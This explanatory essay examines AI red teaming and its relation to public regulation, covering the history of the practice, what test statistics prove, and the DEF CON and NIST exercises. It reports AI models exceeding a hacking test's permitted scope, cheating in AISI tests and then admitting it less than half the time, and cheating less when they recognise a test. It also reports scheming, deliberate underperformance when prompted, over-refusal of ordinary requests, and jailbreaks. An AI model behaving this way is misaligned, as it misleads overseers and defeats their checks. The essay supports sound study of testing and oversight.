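# Red teaming and public regulation of AI systems

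## What are red teaming and regulation, and how can they complement or compete?

Red teaming, also called adversarial testing, means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. With an AI system, this usually means that people or purpose-built programs try to make a model produce something it should not, such as a stranger's private data or a confident falsehood about the law. Public regulation means binding rules that a public authority makes and can enforce. A company's promise to test its models, even a public one, is not regulation in this sense.

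Red teaming became part of the debate over AI regulation in 2023, when policymakers and industry leaders were embracing it as the preferred way to find flaws in AI, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety* (2023). Critics replied that testing is no substitute for law. The two could plausibly complement or compete with each other. Testers can give regulators facts about how systems fail, and regulators can give testers access and make companies act on what they find. But a company or a government can also cite the testing as a reason to do without regulation.

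### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's own forces and red for the enemy. In the Cold War exercises that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in a plan before anyone acted on it. All of these exercises tested a plan or the thinking of the people who had made it.

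Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. Later teams also tried to walk into buildings and to trick employees by phone or email. Success was fairly easy to recognise because a team either got in or didn't.

The exercise changed again with language models. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps that most exercises share: organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results to fix the model and test later ones. The third step nearly always consists of entering prompts, by hand or by program. Majumdar and colleagues object that this is too narrow, because it leaves out the organisation that built the model and the setting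 in which people will use it. The practice has also widened in one respect, since "undesirable" covers far more than a break-in, and somebody has to decide what counts. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point out that when the public has no part in the process, that decision stays with the AI designers.

The best-known official definition, in the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is just as broad. It applies the term "AI red-teaming" to any "structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. Under the definition, dedicated teams "most often" do this by adversarial methods, looking for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Because of the words "most often", testing could count without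 any attack, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* observes. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists what the definition leaves open: which flaws red teaming can be expected to catch, who should take part besides the developer, how to report the findings, and whether red teaming is enough on its own. The order also made some developers report their red-team results to the government. It has since been rescinded, but its core definition remains in the *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency.

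Red teaming is one kind of evaluation, a term that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. A benchmark is another kind. It puts a fixed set of questions to every model, whereas a red teamer changes the attack in response to what the model does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated attacks have blurred this distinction.

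In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. An auditor therefore needs a stated standard or claim to check against, whereas a red team can be useful without either by finding one failure that nobody had thought of. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning from the security literature that people who treat red teaming as an audit may hear less about possible weaknesses, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write red teaming into law.

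### What regulation does that a test does not

Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In a list of questions for organisers of red-teaming exercises, Feffer and colleagues ask them to name this threshold before they start. Testers can work to a threshold, and a company can set its own, but if the harm would fall on people who never agreed to it, the company is choosing on their behalf. A legislature or regulator can make that choice in public and can also prohibit a use outright.

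Public authorities can also require developers to disclose what red teaming finds. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found that the organisers of only three had published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they uncovered. No reporting standard required them to do so. Organisers had good reason to withhold some findings, since findings about national security can help an attacker, but a rule can require developers to show such findings to an authority without publishing them.

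Regulation can also penalize companies that ignore red-team findings. A company under pressure to release a product can read an unfavorable red-team report and release it anyway. A possible fine, or a regulator's power to keep the product off the market, gives its managers a reason to wait.

Law can also give redress to people whom a system has already harmed. Gillespie and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information from its customer-service chatbot. A red team might have caught the fault before a customer relied on it, but it could not have ordered the airline to pay.

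A city might want a chatbot to answer residents' questions about SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. A red team can find out whether the bot invents deadlines or a user can coax it into revealing another applicant's details. A benchmark can also measure how often a model fails. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, built from 459 SNAP scenarios, the best model scored about 77 per cent in October 2026.

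Is 77 per cent good enough? It depends on what the residents would get otherwise. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits 45 hard questions each and showed most of them chatbot suggestions whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 per cent right. Those with a poor bot, right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, reached 57 per cent, and those with a nearly perfect one reached 76. So even a bad chatbot helped on average. But on the easy questions a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds, which means that some clients would get bad advice whom an unaided caseworker would have served well. (Residents using the bot alone would have no caseworker to catch the error.)

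More testing would make these numbers more precise. Someone answerable to the residents would still have to decide whether the city may accept that trade-off, whether a family that loses its food benefits by following the bot's advice gets them back, and whether the money should go to hiring caseworkers instead.

In 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to explain its rules to business owners. Reporters at the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and got answers saying that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The city added a warning not to treat the bot's answers as legal advice but left it online, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The bot stayed up until February 2026. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026),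 a member of the new mayor's transition team had seen the earlier reporting and proposed the bot as a budget cut. The test did contribute to the bot's removal, but only after nearly two years, when the city had a new mayor and a deficit.

### The Data & Society argument

Data & Society, a research institute in New York, made this point more generally in October 2023, the month of the executive order. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues drew on interviews and on fieldwork at that summer's public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They argue that red teaming works well for finding specific vulnerabilities in a technical system but cannot by itself assess or reduce the harms that arise once people use the system. They add that it does not address "the structural gap in regulating the technology in the public interest", by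 which they mean that people lack enforceable protections for their rights and a democratic say in the technologies that affect them.

Most of the brief is about the conditions under which an exercise is worth running.

- **The flaw is well defined.** If the task is to extract a hidden credit card number, everyone can agree when a tester has done it. If the task is to find out whether a system is "fair", the testers will come back with an argument about what fairness means.
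- **Outsiders have access, and the organisers disclose what they find.** When only the company's own engineers take part, they may be too close to the system to imagine how it could fail, and the public has little reason to trust the result.
- **The exercise belongs to a wider assessment.** Testers learn only about the tests they ran. A company that uses the result as a seal of approval is claiming something about all the interactions nobody tried.
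- **Someone has committed people and money to fixing what turns up.** If the system is already in use, this includes a route to redress for those it has harmed.

The New York case fits this list fairly well. The flaw was clear, because the bot was recommending illegal acts, and the testers were outsiders who published their findings. But they could not supply the last condition, so the bot stayed online.

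These conditions are the judgement of people who watched and interviewed practitioners. Friedler and colleagues did not compare exercises that met the conditions with exercises that didn't, so the brief can't show how much each one matters. The condition about contested outcomes also looks less fixed than the others. It is hard to test whether a system is "fair" while everyone means something different by the word. Once a law defines which differences in treatment between groups count as discrimination, testers can look for those differences, even if the definition is poor and people go on disputing it. Part of what the brief describes as a limit of red teaming is therefore a result of missing regulation. The same applies to outside access and the duty to repair, which testers can't secure on their own.

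This is the best argument for treating the two as complements, and the brief reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends using red teaming alongside impact assessments, external audits and public consultation, opening systems to outsiders, being explicit about what an exercise cannot assess, and securing the staff and money for repairs before the exercise begins.

### Insufficient, or in the way?

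The brief argues that red teaming is insufficient without regulation. People who cite it often confuse this with the claim that red teaming displaces regulation, so that lawmakers adopt fewer or weaker rules because the testing has reassured them. The brief comes close to this second claim when it remarks that red teaming was gaining favour amid calls for public oversight, civil rights enforcement and outright bans, but it doesn't try to prove that red teaming set any of these back.

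Red teaming can be insufficient on its own without displacing regulation. Smoke alarms are insufficient without a fire brigade, but no city has closed its fire brigade because people bought smoke alarms. Displacement is also not always harmful. If testing and repair dealt with a hazard adequately, a legislature that skipped the rule would have avoided unnecessary work. Displacement is therefore a problem only where red teaming is also insufficient, and the claim that it occurs needs separate evidence.

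Harm from systems that had passed a serious red-team exercise would support the claim that red teaming is insufficient on its own, and so would known flaws that nobody fixed, as in New York. Limits on what tests can show also bear on the claim. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that for sufficiently rare harms, no ordinary benchmark of feasible size can provide good evidence of safety. Evidence against the claim would be a class of harms that companies had reduced to a tolerable level through testing and repair alone, without legal pressure. This is possible, since Gillespie and colleagues note that business customers want chatbots that behave well, and that the first company to control its products' behavior could capture the market. That incentive should be strongest when a flaw harms the customer, and much weaker when it harms someone who isn't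 buying anything, such as the tenant with the housing voucher.

The claim that red teaming displaces regulation is hard to establish because it depends on what lawmakers would have done otherwise. Evidence for it would include a company or legislator citing red-team results to argue against a bill, or a draft law whose requirements were removed after the industry promised to test its systems. Comparing similar jurisdictions with and without such promises would also help. Laws that require red teaming would be evidence against it, as would regulators using red-team findings to write better rules.

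Feffer and colleagues come closest to claiming that red teaming displaces regulation. After reviewing the six exercises, the research literature and public comments sent to NIST, they conclude that red teaming, as public discourse frames it, "serves more to assuage regulators and other concerned parties" than to solve anything. This is decent evidence that red teaming reassures regulators, but showing displacement would also require evidence that the reassured regulators went on to do less. The 2023 executive order is evidence against displacement, at least while it was in force, because the administration that embraced red teaming also attached a reporting duty to it. The New York case doesn't help answer the question, because the testers were journalists and there is no sign that anyone used their work as a reason to go without a rule.

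Regulation might also discourage good red teaming. If a company can be penalized for a bad finding, its managers have a reason to commission narrow tests and write down as little as possible. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits of AI companies could decay into a "checkbox exercise", and legally required red teaming could too. Evidence of this would be companies running more exercises after a law takes effect but reporting fewer unexpected findings, while users and outside researchers keep finding serious flaws at the same rate as before.

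## What does a red-team result prove?

Lawmakers need to know what a red-team result means before they write laws that rely on red teaming or penalise companies for what testers find. Testers report either that they broke the system or that they tried and failed. How much either report proves depends on choices the organisers made, most of them before the first attack.

### From threat model to retest

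Suppose a city hires a red team to find out whether its SNAP chatbot will reveal one applicant's details to another. The organisers start with a threat model, which states who might cause the harm, how and why. The attacker could be a violent former partner looking for an address, or a thief who wants thousands of Social Security numbers. The former partner is patient and knows a lot about one victim, while the thief uses software, so the two call for different tests. Feffer and colleagues, whose questions for organisers run from planning to repair, also want them to record which version of the model they are testing and which safeguards are switched on. These details matter because the city might test the model alone, while residents use it through a website with its own filters.

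Next the organisers decide how much access testers get. Most testers can only send prompts and read the replies, as a customer would. Some also get a version without safeguards, or the model's internal parameters. Feffer and colleagues ask whether the testers' resources match those of the adversary they are imitating. A team with a week and a small budget can't show what a criminal group could do in a year.

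Then the team attacks, and someone has to judge the replies. If a reply gives an applicant's address, the judge has to check that the applicant exists and lives there, because language models also invent addresses. When there are thousands of replies, organisers often hand the judging to another model, which will flag some harmless replies and miss some harmful ones. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) sets out how to score the judging by counting both kinds of error. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, revised one automated judge several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had picked out. AISI still describes its counts as lower bounds, since the judge may have missed some cases.

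The team's report should describe what the testers tried as well as what they found. Someone with the authority to change the system then has to fix it, and the testers attack again. A useful retest includes close variants of the original attack, because a fix may block one wording but not similar ones. It also includes ordinary questions, such as asking a benefits chatbot about benefits, because a fix can make the system refuse those too. Feffer and colleagues mention earlier research in which safety measures had made models refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

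### One success and three thousand failures

If a tester gets one real address out of the chatbot, the city knows that the chatbot can leak addresses, even if every later attack fails. Failed attacks show only that those particular attempts didn't work.

Even a successful attack proves only that this version failed under these conditions. It doesn't show the city how often the failure will happen. Models generate text partly at random, so an attack that works once may fail the next time. The usual summary figure, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that succeed. Srivastava and colleagues warn that it describes a single session and may not be reproducible, and they suggest averaging over repeated runs.

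A red team may need to repeat an exercise several times to see a fault. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the American company Anthropic, concerns a hacking exercise that AISI set for the company's model Claude Mythos 5. The model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a team would have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong if it ran the exercise once, and a 31 per cent chance if it ran it five times. Even after 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

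What if nothing goes wrong at all? Suppose the city's testers send 3,000 prompts, each drawn independently and at random from the kinds of prompts that residents will send, and the chatbot leaks nothing. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians conventionally set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

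(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 0.1 per cent, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million daily uses.

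An attacker needs only one successful attempt. If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. For 3,000 attempts, the number the testers made, the chance is about 95 per cent.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per million uses at that rate | Chance that 1,000 independent attempts include a success |
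|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 0.1% |

The last row shows why Kaur says benchmarks of feasible size can't provide good evidence about very rare harms. A program might be able to send three million prompts, but a person or program would also have to judge three million replies. If that judge missed even a small share of the leaks, the run could appear to have none.

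### Attackers don't draw prompts at random

The table assumes independent trials with a fixed chance of success. This is a tolerable approximation for failures that ordinary residents trigger by accident, provided the test prompts resemble what residents type, but it does not hold for an attacker.

An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first. Attackers also choose their prompts. A wording that no resident would use by accident in a billion conversations may work nearly every time for someone who knows it. Random testing would almost certainly miss that wording, and the average failure rate would look very low. Once one person finds it, others can copy it without any skill.

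The 63 per cent figure can also be too high. An attacker who repeats the same bad idea 1,000 times has made closer to one attempt than 1,000, and a company that monitors its traffic may close the account long before the thousandth attempt. The figure shows how a small failure rate can create a large risk over many attempts, but it would be a poor forecast for any real system.

For attackers who adapt, a more informative measure is how much work a skilled person needs to do to get past a model's safeguards. AISI's testers have tracked how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the British government's announcement of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This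 is real progress, but every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. A team with only an hour could have broken the older model and reported that the newer one withstood its attacks.

### Who tests, for how long and with what access

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues studied six cases and surveyed 104 research papers, and found no consensus on the scope or structure of red-team exercises or on what counted as success. Some teams looked for threats to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Sixty-nine of the papers dealt with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, so two careful judges could give the same replies different scores.

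The exercises also varied widely in effort. Testers recruited from the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two companies reported red teaming lasting six or seven months before release. Time affected what testers found as well as how much. Some members of the public kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so they may have left harder targets untouched. Specialists with more time chose different risks and explored them in more depth.

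Readers of the published results would have struggled to allow for any of this. One team released all 38,961 of its attacks, but no team gave the full cost of its exercise, and Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a company had dealt adequately with what its testers found. None of the six exercises led a company to withhold its model. But the cases came from public reports and news stories, which may have missed companies that shelved a model after a bad result, since they would have little reason to publicise it.

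Later work suggests that results still depend heavily on the tester. In the studies that Srivastava and colleagues reviewed, programs that wrote new prompts during testing found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed lists did. A test set built for Chinese exposed weaknesses that English-centred sets had missed. If two teams report different success rates for two chatbots, the teams' methods may therefore explain the difference.

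Access matters too, even for experts. In June 2026, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but couldn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on trends in earlier models and some information from Anthropic.

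METR (2026) again tested the successor model, Mythos 5.2, through the interface that customers use, with some additional information from the company. For its broader view, METR refers readers to a separate assessment that drew on far more internal information. METR was testing the model's abilities and did not try to make it misbehave, but what an outside red team can conclude also depends on what the company lets it see.

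Brundage and colleagues propose making this dependence explicit by grading assessments by how much access the assessors had. They describe four levels and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. A finding should therefore be reported with its assumptions and lapse once they no longer hold. A clean report on the March version of the city's chatbot would then expire when the supplier installed a new model in April.

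### Flaws that nobody had listed

Despite these reservations, a regulator might still want red teaming, largely because a rule or a benchmark can cover only the failures that somebody anticipated. In each of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red teaming brought out harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is the best evidence in its favour, and it comes from researchers who are otherwise sceptical of how governments and companies use it.

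AISI came across a more recent surprise while measuring how well models could hack. Its tests ask a model to find a hidden piece of data without leaving set limits, and models kept leaving them. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the figures for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each with 475 runs. The rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Asked afterwards, the models acknowledged having done wrong less than half the time. (Runs on this scale carry a margin of roughly three percentage points either way, even if they are independent. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models may be chance.)

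The starkest case arose by accident, when AISI misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. A legislature would probably not think to write a rule in advance about how a model should behave when a test is broken, but after such an incident an authority could ask developers to check for this behavior. Open-ended testing can therefore help regulators decide what the next rules and benchmarks should cover, even when it can't establish how safe a system is. It does so only for the systems and settings that testers examine, and many harms fall outside any test plan.

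### When the model suspects a test

A system may behave differently in a test than in use, although the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. Volkswagen's engineers designed it to do that, but a language model can recognise a test without anyone having planned it, for instance because the scenario looks contrived. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

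Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested, has become common. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warned, drawing on its tests of models before release, that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of those tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

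It is easy to read too much into the 96 per cent figure. A model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work. If the rate is nearly as high there, the suspicion can't explain much of any difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in use. A model may also suspect a test without changing its behaviour.

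Some evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an online forum post, discusses figures from Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated safety audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic does little to estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

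*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small experiment from the same week, tried to measure the effect. It put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempts models to cheat, with and without an opening line explaining that this was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covers one deliberately obvious situation, and its author calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 can recognise would understate how often it cheats by a factor of about five.

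A larger study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a bias in the opposite direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large difference, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

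The two results may be compatible. The line in the Fable experiment identified the test as a benchmark and described what it measured, so the model may have been responding to the test's purpose. Either way, a regulator can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a few points from every score, because for some models and tests the score would have to be raised.

Retesting also can't settle whether a repair has worked if the model recognises the retest. A 2025 research digest, *AI safety at the frontier*, describes a training method that greatly reduced scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals the developer doesn't want, but part of the improvement reflected the model's awareness that it was being evaluated. In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models did better in their tests, although both had found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according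 to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The reason could be improved training or awareness of the test. If the institute and the developer can't agree on which, a regulator who reads only the scores is unlikely to work it out.

Testers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works, but models now need to write down less. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was for problems that would take about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that support oversight were weakening faster than they had anticipated.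 A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weaker evidence that the model suspected nothing than it was a year or two ago.

### What a regulator can rely on

Evaluation awareness weakens some kinds of evidence much more than others. If the city's red team extracts a real applicant's address, the model has leaked it, even if it suspected a test. Awareness does more damage to tests of what a model will do of its own accord, since a suspicious model may behave better than usual. It could also distort tests of dangerous abilities, because a model might hide what it can do. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's findings from December 2025, notes that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet of them trying to do so spontaneously.

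*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In reconstructions of an AISI test, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that doing so would harm real people. A model that wrongly concludes in a test that nothing is real could do the same outside one, which gives developers good reason not to excuse a bad result on that ground.

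A regulator can act on a well-documented failure, at least by demanding an explanation and a repair. A clean result justifies much less, because it applies only to one version of a system, attacked by particular people with a given amount of time and access. To interpret it, the regulator needs to know how many attacks were tried, how often the human or automated judge was wrong, and how much the results change when the model has evidence that it is being tested. Without this information, the regulator can't tell whether the testers found no serious flaws because the system is very safe or because the exercise was very short.

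Some of the missing evidence can come only from watching systems in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, and acknowledges that each has shortcomings. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between how systems behave in tests and in real use. That comparison requires records of how customers use the product, which OpenAI has. An outside red team or a regulator would need the company's cooperation, or a legal power, to see them.

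## Which public concerns does red teaming leave out?

Testers mostly find the kinds of failure that an exercise's organisers ask them to look for, so even a long, well-staffed and carefully judged exercise can miss things that many people worry about. The organisers of one large public exercise in 2023 released the full list of targets and a count of how much attention each one got.

### Twenty-one challenges at DEF CON

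In August 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran a competition at DEF CON, the Las Vegas hacker conference where Friedler and colleagues did part of their fieldwork. Visitors could attack language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The White House backed the event, and its official account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), called the competition the first public assessment of its kind.

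Participants chose from 21 challenges, and the organisers had defined success for each in advance. According to the slides of initial data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models in two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45 per cent, although it is 42 per cent when calculated from these totals. People submitted a conversation only when they thought they had succeeded, so neither figure is the rate at which the models failed. Accepted submissions made up about 15 per cent of all conversations.

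The organisers' full report followed in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary. The numbers of people, models and topics match the slides. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives 2,702 as the number of submissions, apparently leaving out the rejected ones. The models were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into false statements. The methods that worked best resembled ordinary use, such as asking for a story or a role play. A user who spoke with authority on a subject could get the model to agree with something false, and the organisers warned that people may do this by accident.

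Crouse (2023) reports in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that the organisers shared data from the challenge with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. They also released a dataset that developers could use to measure how often a model refuses a request or produces abuse. But the dataset doesn't identify which company's model wrote which answer. The systems also weren't comparable, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied products with extra filtering. An outsider therefore can't tell which company did worst, or check a year later whether it had fixed anything. The companies may well have made fixes, but the report's summary doesn't mention any, and the testers have no way of finding out.

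The list of challenges also shaped what people tested. The table shows the three challenges that drew the most conversations, the two that drew the fewest, and two about prejudice against groups.

| Challenge | What the tester had to make the model do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Reveal a hidden card number | 2,350 |
| Bad math | Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 |
| Network security | Add the tester to a company's administrators | 1,378 |
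| Demographic negative biases | Assert that some group of people is less "valuable" than others | 773 |
| Demographic stereotypes | Make a false statement based on a broad assumption about a group | 720 |
| Citizen rights misinformation | Give false information about the rights of US citizens | 275 |
| Overcorrection | Treat similar questions about a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 |

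The credit card challenge drew more conversations than the three challenges about the treatment of groups combined. One likely reason is that participants competed for points and could tell at once whether a card number had appeared. The card number may also have been hard to extract, so that people needed several attempts, which makes the counts only a rough guide to what interested them.

The organisers linked each challenge to a principle in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document that the White House had issued in 2022. The challenges cover four of the Blueprint's five principles: safety and effectiveness, protection from discrimination, privacy, and notice and explanation. None of the 21 challenges covers the fifth, that people should be able to opt out of an automated system and reach a human being. It is hard to see how one could, because whether a benefits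 applicant can speak to a caseworker depends on the agency's staffing and rules, which testers cannot discover by prompting the model.

### When people disagree about what counts as harm

The DEF CON organisers chose narrow definitions, which avoided the kind of argument about fairness that Friedler and colleagues describe. Most false statements counted only if a grader could check them on Wikipedia, and a contradiction had to be obvious to a third party. In the challenge on negative biases, the model had to assert that some group mattered less, deserved fewer rights or had less moral worth.

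The graders could not have got through 6,384 submissions without definitions like these, but the definitions catch crude failures more readily than subtle ones. Graders using them would fail a model that calls immigrants worthless but might pass one that advises a landlord to "be careful" with applicants from a certain neighbourhood, though far more people would meet the second kind of prejudice in practice.

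NIST made a similar compromise in 2024, when it piloted Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Red teamers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, a meal planner ignore dietary restrictions and a travel planner invent facts. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, and unsuitable meals for risks such as harmful bias, according to the instructions reprinted in NIST (2025).

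Testing a harmless substitute, such as a meal planner, spares testers from handling dangerous material and makes the results easier to grade. But the meal planner is a poor substitute for testing bias, because people disagree about when unequal treatment is unfair, whereas everyone agrees that a person with a nut allergy shouldn't get a recipe with nuts. Even in these simple cases, NIST's annotators were sometimes unsure whether an application had broken its rules, answering "unable to determine" in 111 of one set of 741 judgements (15 per cent).

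Gillespie and colleagues ask whose values go into the definitions of harm that red teams use. They write that red teams have had to make up their own lists of harms, often while designers were still wondering what to test for. When social media companies began removing harmful posts, they also relied at first on their own engineers and other employees, and often underestimated the abuse that women and racial and sexual minorities faced. Gillespie and colleagues expect AI companies to repeat the mistake if they keep these judgements private. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, argue from that history and don't measure what any red team has missed. They say outsiders have had too little access to commercial red teams to know.

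They also raise concerns about the people who do the work. An employee may be unable to refuse a red-teaming task, and a non-disclosure agreement may stop them from raising a concern in public. Outside experts often receive computing credits or prestige instead of money. Anthropic once hired several hundred untrained online workers to "make the AI behave badly" and then judge the replies for harm, and companies increasingly buy such labour from contractors overseas. Hiring testers this way affects the results, since a pieceworker has little reason to dispute the client's idea of harm. Testers who spend their days drawing out descriptions of abuse or violence may also suffer for it, as content moderators have, and a report on the model's failures would not normally mention these testers.

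DEF CON's organisers tried another way of defining a flaw in 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes this second event as less flashy and more procedural than the first. The organisers published documentation for an open model called OLMo, deliberately included unachievable claims about its performance, and challenged hackers to disprove them. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 in bounties. The organisers defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design".

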